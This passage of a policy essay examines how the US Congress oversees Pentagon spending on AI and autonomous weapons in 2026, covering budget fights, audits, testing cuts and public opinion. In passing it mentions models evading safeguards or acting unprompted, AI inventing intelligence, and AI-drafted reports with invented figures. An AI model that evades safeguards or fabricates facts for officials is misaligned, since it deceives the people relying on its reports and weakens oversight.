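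Money that lasts several years weakens the yearly review. Agencies have only two years to commit ordinary research funds to new contracts, so an agency that delays has to explain itself fairly soon. Hurst wanted reconciliation money partly because it would give the Pentagon more time. A long contract can also bind later legislators. The House bill lets the Pentagon sign seven-year deals for some interceptors, and the Senate appropriators warn that such deals lock up a growing share of the budget unless the base budget has enough money for them. They also call it "at best, a contradiction in terms" to start multiyear contracts with one-time money.

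Splitting a request between two bills can make even a precise budget line misleading. The Pentagon asked for 32 F-35s in the base budget and 53 through reconciliation. House appropriators found that it had put the full cost of some radars and other parts in one bill or the other, and had assumed prices from an unsigned contract. On their assumptions, the base request would buy six aircraft, not 32. DAWG's $1 billion raises a similar doubt, because the Pentagon planned it as a fiftieth of a larger programme and it isn't obvious what that money can do alone.

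Loans are even harder to judge by the size of a budget line. The House bill gives the Office of Strategic Capital $216 million, which supports $2.16 billion in lending. The Pentagon can also buy shares in companies. Defense Daily reports that the House Armed Services Committee was "concerned" about a $1 billion stake the Pentagon took in L3Harris's rocket-motor business. The Pentagon had already invested by then, so the committee could criticize the deal but not easily prevent it.

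### What a failed audit means

Congress also needs to know where the money went, but the Pentagon's records are poor. It has failed all nine department-wide audits since they began in 2018, most recently in November 2026. Hurst told reporters that the most important development was a change in audit strategy, and the department says it can pass in 2028. The House bill would provide $250 million to speed up its move to an auditable financial system.

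Suppose a depot's accounts list 500 small drones worth $10 million. An auditor might choose 50 entries, look for the drones and ask for the invoices. If the staff can find only 38 of the 50, and a dozen other drones on the shelves aren't on the list, the auditor can't vouch for the $10 million. When this happens in enough places, the auditor can't give the department's accounts a clean opinion, and the department fails the audit.

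The missing drones may be in another depot, or on the shelf under an old serial number, so they haven't necessarily been stolen. Passing an audit wouldn't mean that the Pentagon had spent wisely, because auditors of financial statements test only the records. The accounts can show the right price for a drone that crashes whenever an enemy jams its radio. Congress still has to ask engineers and soldiers whether the product works, and consider whether the country needed it.

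Bad records weaken almost every budget tool a legislature has. A committee that doesn't know how many drones the Pentagon owns can't easily tell how many more the Pentagon needs. It may also struggle to find out whether money stayed in the budget line it voted for, or how much an office has left to spend. Small drones will presumably be harder to track than aircraft carriers, because armies buy them by the thousand, change them often and lose many in use.

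Failed audits have had little effect on the size of the budget. News of the ninth failure came in the same week as the Senate appropriators' bill for nearly $1.1 trillion. If legislators cut soldiers' pay or ship maintenance, they would punish people who don't keep the accounts. Withholding part of a new programme's money until its inventory is in order would penalise the office responsible, but a committee member would have to push for it.

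### Factories at home

Committees protect local industry as well as public money, and they often add funds for weapons that the Pentagon didn't request. House appropriators provided over $1.5 billion for the E-7, a radar aircraft that the Air Force had tried to cancel. Tom Cole, who chairs the committee, comes from Oklahoma, where the aircraft will probably be based. There was also a military argument for the E-7, because operations in Iran had exposed gaps that it could fill, and the Air Force had changed its mind.

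Destroyers have similar support in Congress. Defense Daily reports that Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and both senators from Maine pressed the Navy over its request for only one destroyer. Shipyards in those two states build the Navy's destroyers. Both armed services committees authorized a second ship, and the Senate appropriators approved $1.9 billion for it.

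Autonomous machines can also benefit from this. House appropriators added $240 million for Gray Eagle drones for the Army National Guard, an established aircraft that they could name, count and assign to units. The Senate Armed Services Committee authorized an increase of more than $1 billion for unmanned vessels, which exceeds DAWG's entire base request. DAWG has no comparable group of supporters. It plans to keep changing its designs and suppliers, so few towns have a factory that depends on it. If it buys one model in large numbers for ten years, its budget will probably become much harder to cut, whether or not the model still performs well.

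Additions like these give citizens some influence, since legislators are responding to people who can vote for them. But the gains go to the workers and owners of particular firms, while taxpayers everywhere share the cost. Residents who want a drone factory in their town may also have no opinion on what the drones should be allowed to do.

### Did Congress reject the order or just the bill?

On one reading, Congress did what a legislature should do with an enormous and vague request. Leading Republicans wouldn't fund it through reconciliation, a special budget procedure, and the money didn't come through. Calvert, who leads the House defence appropriators, said the programmes deserved "full scrutiny" and belonged in the base budget. Senate appropriators then went through the reconciliation request and kept nearly all the money for new missile contracts, just over half of the money for Golden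 Dome and about a tenth of the drone money. It looks as if they ranked the programmes deliberately.

The legislators' choices lean slightly towards protection. The $2 billion for defence against drones is about 14% of what the Pentagon wanted for that purpose through reconciliation, while DAWG's extra $3 billion is about 8% of the rest. The budget headings may not match exactly, so this comparison is only suggestive. Such choices matter to citizens because interceptors usually threaten neighbouring countries less than offensive weapons do.

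The other reading is that Congress limited the total and scarcely examined the purpose. Nearly all the public objections were about procedure. Senate appropriators wrote that their goals needed steady yearly increases, and that none would be achieved "by one-time infusions of cash alone". Calvert said he believed the programmes were as critical as the Pentagon claimed. Bacon wanted the money too, but feared there weren't enough votes. None of them argued in these exchanges that the country needed fewer or different autonomous weapons.

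Appropriators also had their own reason to dislike the plan, because reconciliation would have let the armed services committees write the defence section, as in 2025, and left appropriators with less to decide. Their criticism could still be right, and Rogers, whose committee would have gained from a new bill, also thought such a bill had no chance. But a committee can defend its power over spending without asking what drone swarms will be ordered to do.

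The committees' handling of the $1 billion in the base budget is better evidence, because they could easily have changed that sum. Three of them approved exactly what the Pentagon requested. The House appropriators' summary of their bill mentions DAWG twice, both times to give the amount. The same committee cut tens of millions of dollars from missiles and asked detailed questions about a battleship. Members may have asked harder questions about DAWG in closed briefings, but if they did, the amount did not change as a result.

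The size of the overall budget also makes it hard to see 2026 as a year of restraint. McDougal calculates that the $1.1 trillion in the committees' bills is about $242 billion more than the previous year's base budget, and still $91 billion more if the earlier figure includes reconciliation money. The Senate appropriators added some $92 billion for their own priorities but ended within about $25 million of the requested total, so they must have taken roughly as much from other items. They did this partly by paying for several large ships in instalments, which leaves part of the bill for later years.

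The second reading fits the public record better, though refusing the money was still an exercise of power. If the refusal holds, more than $45 billion of the drone order won't go ahead in 2027, and legislators didn't need to understand autonomous warfare to block it. Congress can stop an order by doing nothing, but to change what the order is for, someone has to write a narrower budget line or a condition and win a majority for it, which takes more knowledge and agreement.

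The Pentagon hasn't withdrawn the idea. Hurst said in the spring that if reconciliation failed, officials would go back to the White House and work with Congress on "a new strategy". The House appropriators considered only the base request for 2027, according to their report, which is quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Congress Questions Pentagon Spending and the Future of Trump’s Battleship*. For 2028, they want documents that let them judge the full cost of each programme, whichever kind of bill is meant to fund it.

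## Can legislators and the public see what is being ordered?

House appropriators want fuller cost documents for 2028. But it is hard to judge a cost without knowing what the money is for, and the purpose of the $2.4 billion "AI-Enabled Deterrence" line in the Pentagon's budget overview is secret.

Other secret programmes in the same document are less obscure. The Department of War also withholds the details of a $7.7 billion satellite system, but it discloses that the satellites will use radar to track targets in the air. That is enough for a taxpayer to ask whether aircraft already do the job. "AI-Enabled Deterrence", however, could be a weapon, a surveillance system or a program that predicts what a foreign government will do next, and most people would feel differently about each. The name is also a little puzzling, because a weapon deters only a rival who knows or suspects that it exists.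 Perhaps the Pentagon plans to reveal it later or hint at it in private.

Intelligence spending is even harder to see. After each fiscal year the Director of National Intelligence has to publish one total for the national intelligence programme, and the Pentagon publishes another for military intelligence. For 2024 these were $76.5 billion and $29.8 billion, or $106.3 billion together. Neither figure shows how much was spent on AI. If the agencies spent $2 billion instead of $1 billion on software that reads intercepted messages, the total would rise by less than 1%, and an outsider couldn't distinguish that from a rise in staff pay.

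### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes two ways for a legislature to watch the agencies it funds. In police-patrol oversight, legislators or their auditors examine a selection of an agency's work, whether or not anyone has complained. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators write rules that let outsiders learn what the agency is doing and object, and they step in when someone objects.

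Scholars had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it rarely inspected agencies' work on its own initiative. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that legislators sensibly prefer to respond to complaints, an approach they called "fire alarms" in contrast to "police patrols". They argued that legislators on patrol spend much of their time checking work that turns out to be fine, whereas complaints direct them to something that has upset somebody. The people affected do the watching at their own expense, and they are grateful to the legislator who helps them. Complaints also show legislators what a vague law should have forbidden.

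Alarms might work quite well when a veterans' hospital buys software to read scans. If the software misses tumours, patients and doctors will eventually notice, and competing suppliers will have a reason to help them complain.

Hardly anyone could raise an alarm about the intelligence agency's tool for ranking 40,000 reports a day. People whom a neglected warning would have saved never learn of it. The residents whose names the tool scores don't know it exists. Companies often protest when they lose an ordinary contract, but they can't protest a competition they never heard about. The analysts do know about the tool, but they risk losing their jobs or going to prison if they tell a reporter. Secrecy therefore leaves legislators relying on patrols, the kind of oversight they have the least reason to do.

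Employees can still take complaints about secret work to an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) or to the intelligence committees. House Oversight Democrats (2025) said that countless audits and investigations by inspectors general began with such complaints, in a letter asking Pete Hegseth for documents about his overhaul of the Pentagon inspector general's office. They feared the overhaul would discourage whistleblowers. The letter is partisan and doesn't establish that fewer people have come forward.

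*Eyes on Spies* (2011), by the political scientist Amy Zegart, explains why legislators also have little reason to check on intelligence agencies routinely. Voters seldom reward this work, and few interest groups press for it. The subject takes years to learn, yet House rules limit how long a member can sit on the intelligence committee. The committee also has less power over the agencies because the appropriations committees control their budgets. A member can't campaign on discovering that a targeting model fails in snow, as she could on a destroyer being built at her local shipyard.

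AI changes one part of this argument, since it has brought rich, well-organised companies into secret work. But these companies mostly want to sell to the agencies, so they have much more reason to tell a legislator that an order is too small than that it is unwise.

### Does oversight make a country weaker?

Michael Colaresi argued in *Democracy Declassified* (2014) that good oversight can make a democracy more effective. A government needs secrecy to surprise its enemies, but it can also use secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. Citizens can't tell which it is doing while the secret lasts, so they may refuse to support even a programme that would protect them. Officials often see oversight as a security risk, though, because each extra person who knows a secret might give it away.

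Colaresi proposes letting officials keep secrets now, provided that others can examine them later. Legislators need the power to obtain records, and the public needs freedom-of-information laws and a press that can publish what it finds. Officials who expect their records to be opened have a reason to behave well, so citizens have a reason to trust them in the meantime. Colaresi found that democracies with stronger oversight of this kind tended to do better in international disputes.

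That comparison covers few countries, and well-run governments may simply be better at both oversight and foreign policy. The mechanism is still plausible, and an enemy would not learn too much from the openness, because most of it comes after the information has lost its military value.

Investigators can inspect an AI system's past use only if the agency has kept the right records. A paper file from 2026 will still be readable in 2036, but a supplier may replace an AI model every month. If nobody stores the old versions, the settings and a record of what users asked, investigators will have the contract but won't be able to reproduce what the system did. A legislature that accepts secrecy today should therefore ask the agency to archive all of these.

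### Who may see more?

Members of Congress don't need the security clearance that their staff need, but agencies and committee rules still restrict what each member learns.

| Who | What they may see | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The title and cost of a classified budget line, and yearly intelligence totals | Little or nothing about purpose |
| Any member of Congress | Usually the classified annexes to defence and intelligence bills, in a secure room | No copies, and no discussion outside |
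| Defence and intelligence committees | Secret briefings and detailed budget papers, with help from cleared staff | No public use of what they learn |
| Chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees | Special access programmes that the Pentagon has exempted from normal reporting | Their colleagues may not know |
| Eight congressional leaders | The most sensitive covert operations, if the president restricts notice to them | Usually no help from staff |

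The committees that handle the $2.4 billion line can presumably read its details, but they may not be able to understand them. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, heard a briefing on a secret surveillance programme that he could not discuss with his staff. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly evaluate it.

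A briefing on AI could easily leave a senator in the same position. Suppose an official tells her that a program for finding missile launchers is 95% accurate. It scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. It finds 95 of the launchers but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 vehicles, which is 495. Only about one in six of the 590 vehicles it flags is a launcher. A staff member who knows some statistics would ask about this straight away, but may not be in the briefing.

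A legislator who understands a secret also can't necessarily warn the public about it. Senator Ron Wyden said in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he couldn't explain why. Two years later a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked documents showing that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Wyden could have revealed the secret in the Senate chamber, where the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say, but he would have risked losing access to secret information in the future.

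Britain relies mainly on the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, which has nine members from both houses, none of them ministers. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. The committee oversees MI5 (domestic intelligence), MI6 (foreign intelligence), GCHQ (which intercepts communications) and parts of other departments, such as Defence Intelligence.

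In some ways the British committee is weaker than its American counterparts. It can't deny an agency funding, it generally can't examine an ongoing operation, and ministers can withhold some information from it. The prime minister also reads its reports first and can remove passages. The committee gave Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public didn't see it until July 2020, after an election and a long wait for a new committee. In 2023 the committee complained that no prime minister had met it since 2014.

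Its published reports do use asterisks to mark where the government has removed something, so a reader can see the argument around each gap. American budget papers could copy this practice. For the $2.4 billion line, they might describe the task and how officials tested the system, but leave out the target and the method.

The division of work between committees would complicate oversight of AI in either country. The same model might be used both in a GCHQ tool that ranks intercepted messages and in a drone swarm for the army. The British committee could ask about the GCHQ tool, but the drone swarm would normally fall to the House of Commons Defence Committee, which sees fewer secrets.

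### How well do the patrols work?

Congress monitors AI purchases mainly through GAO, its audit office. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviewed 13 purchases, for which auditors read 44 contracts and agreements. The auditors chose the nine civilian purchases with the help of public inventories and news reports, but for the Pentagon's four they had to use a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. GAO has noted elsewhere that the Pentagon is exempt from the inventory of AI uses that other agencies submit, so citizens can look up how the veterans' department uses AI but not how the army does.

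The auditors found problems that outsiders were unlikely to report. The federal disaster agency couldn't share an AI system's damage assessments with its state partners because it hadn't obtained the rights to the data. Officials at the veterans' department struggled to judge competing bids because they had too few experts. At the General Services Administration, a supplier of maintenance software added a chatbot that nobody had asked for, more or less taking over the job of deciding what to request.

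None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases. All accepted GAO's recommendation to start. Without those lessons, the next official to buy a similar system will negotiate from scratch with a company that has negotiated many such sales.

GAO's review of 13 purchases took 18 months, from October 2024 to April 2026. According to its *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, Pentagon officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February. At that rate, auditors would need more than 40 years to examine them all. GAO could assign more people, and it chose a varied sample rather than a representative one because it wanted to find common difficulties. But suppliers are expected to deliver new models within 30 days of release, so auditors will often be describing software that has since changed, although their findings about contract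 terms should stay relevant for longer.

The October review covered what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that, as of February 2026, the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts. That is one person for every 126 uses. These staff write guidance and leave much of the work to the armed services and agencies, so nobody expects them to check every system, but the vacancies must limit how much help they can give.

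The Pentagon also has a council that is supposed to coordinate this work. It didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Meanwhile the Air Force was setting up its own rules and had trouble finding out what other parts of the department did. The Pentagon has accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's roles and deal with the staffing. An earlier GAO recommendation, to set a timetable for identifying the department's AI workforce, was still open in September 2025.

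GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases the respondents said no requirement matched the department's principles for Responsible AI, and in three they weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. The sample is tiny. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying than the missing requirements, because a system can be safe without paperwork that matches a set of principles.

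Even a fully staffed Responsible AI office would have a conflict of interest as an inspector, because part of its job is to speed up adoption. Its parent, the CDAO, reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025. It now reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and one of the department's most enthusiastic promoters of AI. GAO adds that under Hegseth's strategy, Responsible AI now means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

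### The office that tests weapons

Congress created a more independent inspector, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The director oversees realistic trials of new weapons and reports on them to both the defence secretary and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Of the 126 posts, 106 had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*.

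The office has since recovered to 45 posts, a little over a third of what it had. By January 2026 the cyber programme had nine of its former ten posts, but the area covering land and expeditionary warfare had five of its former 19, according to tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the cuts also abolished a directorate whose subjects included emerging technologies. Those technologies presumably included AI.

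The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Some of those removed had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, so the cuts don't explain the whole fall. The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes than before, some in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because Hegseth's order had stopped work on the contract with the institute that managed the data.

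New technology often goes through a faster process that the Pentagon calls the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the Pentagon's testing office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 projects in this process, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in 2024 to increase oversight of them. The office's staff fear that the armed services could choose the faster process partly to avoid the tests that the law requires for major weapons.

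Hegseth called the functions he cut redundant and expected to save $300 million a year. He later described his general approach to buying weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That means accepting more faulty purchases so that troops get equipment sooner. This could be right in a war, because a drone with known faults may be far better than no drone.

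But troops can only work around faults that somebody has found and written down. GAO warned of weapons arriving with "undocumented shortfalls", though Defense News notes that GAO didn't identify a case of this. That is only partly reassuring, because an office that tests less will also find fewer failures. The savings are also small, at about half a percent of what the Pentagon wanted for autonomous drones in 2027 alone.

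The public has lost information too. The testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026, according to a letter from members of both armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Withdrawing reports that had been public for years does little to keep them from rivals, because any competent foreign intelligence service will already have copies. The risk of rivals reading such reports is a better reason to be careful about what goes into them. The testing office also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected its work.

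Inspectors general can examine secret systems, but they may have to keep their conclusions secret too. The DoD Office of Inspector General lists a joint evaluation, dated February 2026, of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had integrated the Pentagon's Maven system. The report is classified, so outsiders can see that the evaluation took place but not learn its findings.

### Should AI write the reports to Congress?

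There is a decent case for letting AI draft the Pentagon's reports to Congress, which Emil Michael says cuts the work on his from 200 hours to five. The number of required reports grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO data cited by Rogelberg. If AI saved 195 hours on each one, the Pentagon would free about 273,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 135 people. Some of them could check facts, and some overdue reports might reach Congress. A model may also write more clearly than a tired official, and spending five weeks on a report doesn't guarantee that a person will get it right.

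But officials spent some of those 200 hours finding things out. An official who has to explain why half the drones in a unit are grounded may call the unit and hear about a fault that is in no document. Michael described loading "all the papers" into the system and asking for a draft. A draft made that way can draw only on what is in the papers, and with fewer testers there will be fewer papers about what went wrong.

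Checking also takes time. If a report contains 300 factual statements, five hours allows one minute for each and leaves no time for drafting. An invented figure can do more harm in a report to Congress than in a memo, because it can influence a vote, and next year's model may pick it up from the old report and repeat it. At the hearing, legislators may also be questioning an official who signed the report without working through it.

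Saving money is not a good reason to take that risk. The Department of War estimated that preparing its overview of the $350 billion request cost about $16,000, nearly all of it for labour. When so much money depends on a document, even a small loss of accuracy could cost far more than the labour saved.

So far the praise has come from officials who were pleased with their own teams' reports. Committee staff would be better judges, and they could ask the Pentagon to name the person who checked each report and to supply the documents behind it. GAO could check a random sample of the reports' statements. Even if officials used 50 of the saved hours for checking, they would finish in 55 hours instead of 200. Agencies could hide things from Congress before AI, but now an honest agency might also mislead Congress without noticing.

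### Who raised the alarm in 2026?

Senators tried several times during the year to find out what the Pentagon had ordered and whether it worked. In July, Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth that Congress had not received the terms of the agreements with eight companies to run AI on classified networks. She asked for the full contract language, for any limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and how the Pentagon checks targeting information that AI produces. As a member of the minority party, she could not compel an answer, because a committee subpoena normally needs the majority's support.

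Reporters have similar difficulties, which is why The Intercept had to sue for the 2025 agreements.

In September three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations into two reported AI failures, according to *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026), which quotes their letter. One was a strike in Minab, Iran, in which a targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. In the other, American forces reportedly abandoned an operation to intercept a target after Special Operations Command Pacific distributed intelligence that AI may have invented. The senators also complained about the Pentagon's treatment of a supplier that had publicly resisted some military uses. IANS points out that the material they released doesn't establish that either failure happened as described.

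In their letter, the senators cited "public reports", though few legislators have better access to military secrets. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, Reed on Armed Services and Coons on the defence appropriations subcommittee. They may have known more than they could say. But they also asked investigators whether there had been other significant failures that nobody had disclosed, which suggests that they didn't know and were relying on what somebody had told the press.

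They wanted inspectors general to have unrestricted access. This matters because a defence secretary can legally stop an inspector general's investigation on certain national security grounds, though Congress has to be told. With unrestricted access, inspectors could establish whether the AI was at fault or had been given bad data, such as an outdated map, which can also mislead a human planner. Bad data needs a different remedy from a model that makes things up.

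Suppliers could also warn of misuse. In March, senators asked AI companies what responsibility they would have to tell Congress if the Pentagon used their products unlawfully, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). A supplier knows what it agreed to provide, and its engineers may notice strange requests. But on a classified network it may not see what users type, and it could lose a large customer by reporting misuse.

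A bill that Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed in October would make large suppliers report some problems. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the main terms. Companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have:

- 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
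- seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying conduct by a model, once they had judged the problem to be material
- to certify at least every 90 days that the information they had given about their models and security was still accurate and complete.

They would also have to disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. Buyers badly need this information, and the bill has support from both parties. The dollar threshold would leave out smaller firms, including some that might supply drone software.

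The companies would send these reports to the Pentagon, so legislators would depend on the Pentagon to pass them on. A rule requiring the companies to send the armed services committees a copy at the same time would be simple to write. Even then, the reports would mostly concern models that misbehave or suppliers with poor security. If the intelligence agency gave its ranking tool a feed of tips about residents and the tool ranked them perfectly, the supplier would have no malfunction to report.

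## Do elections affect what AI a government orders?

A voter who has never heard of the intelligence agency's ranking tool can still help remove the politicians who let the agency buy it. Voters might influence what AI a government orders by punishing bad results or by choosing between parties that promise different things. Politicians might also avoid what they expect voters to punish.

The standard model of how voters punish officeholders is John Ferejohn's *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986). Voters in the model can't see how hard an officeholder works. They see only the result, which also depends on luck, so they set a minimum result and re-elect anyone who achieves it.

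Suppose, with invented numbers, that the result is the officeholder's effort multiplied by how favourable conditions are, and that voters demand a result of 10. In a good year, with conditions at 2, she needs an effort of 5. In a bad year, with conditions at 0.5, she needs 20. If staying in office is worth 12 units of effort to her, she does just enough in the good year and makes no effort in the bad one. She would make no effort in either year if voters demanded 30, and very little if they demanded 2. But with a sensible standard, voters can get a politician to work for them even if they know nothing about policy.

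To punish a government for the AI it orders, voters need to see a result, pay enough attention to notice it and know clearly who is to blame. To choose between programmes, they also need a rival who offers something different and keeps her word. Elections require the least of voters when a politician drops a plan in advance because an opponent could tell them about it, but she has no such reason to drop it if she expects nobody to find out.

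### Can voters judge a military AI order?

A drone fleet is meant mainly to deter attacks. After a peaceful year, voters can't tell whether the fleet deterred an enemy or nobody was planning to attack, so they can't measure its success. Failures are easier to see, though secrecy hides many of them.

Voters also give military AI little attention. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, point out that most people encounter it only indirectly and probably judge it by shortcuts, such as how they feel about AI in general. And because one vote has to cover every issue, a voter who dislikes autonomous weapons but agrees with her congressman about hospital bills will probably vote for him, and he won't learn her views on weapons from her vote.

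Blame is hard to assign too. In the strike on Minab, a targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. The fault might lie with the officers, the people who maintained the data, the supplier, Pete Hegseth or the legislators who funded the system. Voters could remove only the legislators in November 2026. Hegseth holds an appointed post, and President Trump wasn't on the ballot and can't run again.

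A rival party with a different AI policy may be the hardest thing for voters to find. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken from 27 February to 3 March, 57% said the costs of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% said the opposite (Washington Times, 2026). Respondents trusted neither party to handle the problems AI would create. The parties differ on military spending and on the war with Iran, but a voter who wants stricter rules for targeting software can't easily tell which party to choose.

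### What do people want AI to do in war?

People are clearest about wanting humans to control lethal force. In a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February by ITIF, a technology policy think tank, 79% said a human should always make the final decision before lethal force is used, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans (*Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026).

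Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults more detailed questions on 6–8 March for ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). ARI is an advocacy group on AI policy. The table combines strong and weak answers.

| What Morning Consult asked | Yes or support | No or oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should AI weapons ever be allowed to decide alone to kill in war? | 29% | 57% | 14% |
| Should a human operator have to approve lethal force by an AI system? | 73% | 12% | 15% |
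| Should the government be allowed to use AI to track citizens' communications and movements continuously? | 24% | 62% | 14% |
| Should there be limits on the government's AI surveillance, to protect privacy and constitutional rights? | 57% | 26% | 17% |

The first two questions are nearly the same, but the number of people who accepted a machine that decides on its own to kill was more than double the number who opposed a rule against it. Some of them may have thought such weapons acceptable in rare cases but still wanted the rule. Others may have misread the first question, which was worded more like a yes-or-no question but had "agree" and "disagree" as answers. The last question mentions constitutional rights, and fewer people would probably have supported limits if it had mentioned terrorist attacks.

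Both polls took place during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute gave voters two clear positions to choose between and someone to blame. *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Change Research's survey of 1,541 registered voters on 8–12 March, found that nearly half sided with the company over Hegseth. Republicans want a human to make the final decision as much as Democrats do, but they are less willing to let a company insist on it. In ITIF's poll, 58% of Democrats said companies should be allowed to restrict such military uses of their models, compared with 43% of Republicans.

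In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Germany and the United States. The survey described six military uses of AI, some lethal and some not, with different amounts of human control. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Support for military AI in general depended most on whether people thought AI was beneficial, and next on how willing they were to use military force.

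People who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suggest that some people think their country can't do without a dangerous technology. If so, neither a government nor its critics can count on worry about AI to reduce demand for it.

The Chinese answers suggest that people in both rival countries have the same objection. But Chinese respondents may have been careful about what they told a pollster, and they can't vote their leaders out over this objection.

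### Staying ahead of China

People answer quite differently when asked about rivals. The Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026) interviewed 1,254 adults between 26 May and 3 June. Of the roughly half who heard a list of worries about China, 75% were concerned about it developing more advanced AI than the United States. In the full sample, 82% agreed that a strong American military is essential to peace and prosperity.

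Public support for a weapon can also depend on whether a rival already has it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit. In the poll, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first.

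However, many people seem to want their country to develop AI-controlled weapons but hold them in reserve. In the memo on its February poll, ITIF (2026) reports that 49% wanted the country to research such weapons but not deploy them, while only 21% favoured deployment. A politician who hears "don't let China win" and concludes that voters want drones that choose their own targets is therefore misreading many of them.

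Despite concern about China, many Americans would accept a deal that benefits the United States even if it also strengthens its rival. The Reagan Institute asked about a trade agreement that would ease restrictions on selling China advanced technology with possible military uses. In return, China would provide rare earth minerals and buy more American farm products. Respondents favored the agreement by 48% to 44%.

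Poll answers on defence spending depend heavily on whether the question mentions a need or a price. The Reagan Institute told respondents that the war with Iran had used up missiles that might take five years to replace, and 63% then called it extremely or very important to expand the country's capacity to make military equipment. Responsible Statecraft's *Dems use war to launch fiery salvo against Pentagon spending* cites a poll in which 65% opposed raising the Pentagon's budget from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Many people could hold both views. The Reagan Institute promotes a strong military and Responsible Statecraft generally argues for restraint, so each has a reason to prefer its version of the question.

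### Did the 2026 midterms change the order?

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026 and will take over in January (Miller, *Balance of power latest*, 2026).

Voters were thinking mostly about prices. Navigator, a progressive polling project, asked 3,000 midterm voters to pick the five issues that mattered most to their vote. Inflation and the cost of living came first at 60%, followed by jobs and the economy at 39% and healthcare at 34% (Xu, Tang and Smedley, *The Receipts*, 2026). Social Security and Medicare, corruption, and immigration came next. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That poll had no partisan sponsor and a much larger sample than Navigator's, with about 80,000 voters in all 50 states.

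The war with Iran also influenced some votes, but nobody could tell from a vote against the war what the voter wanted done about targeting software. Votes about immigration may be more likely to affect which AI a government orders. In Navigator's survey, 33% named immigration and ICE, the agency that arrests and deports people, as a reason to vote against a candidate. If such an agency uses AI to choose whom to stop, voters angry about the stops could end up restricting the AI without having thought about it. Voters in Ferejohn's model, who look only at results, would affect AI orders in this way.

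Within three days, McDougall (2026) judged in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer an option, and noted that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about a $1 trillion cap. That is presumably Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat.

The election can't have caused the $350 billion request's earlier failure, because three committees had left the money out months before the vote. In June Susan Collins had already called the Pentagon's reliance on reconciliation "a terrible risk" (Novelly 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). The election did create a deadline, because from January Republicans will need Democratic help to use reconciliation. After that, money that already seemed unlikely to come will be almost impossible to get.

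Fear of voters is a more plausible cause. In April the United States Studies Centre reported that many Republicans were wary of backing higher military spending as the midterms approached, because the war was hurting voters economically and Republicans might be blamed for cuts to welfare and education. In July House Republicans proposed $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion, and the House adopted the budget resolution containing it by only two votes. According to *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026), the Senate didn't vote on a budget resolution before the election.

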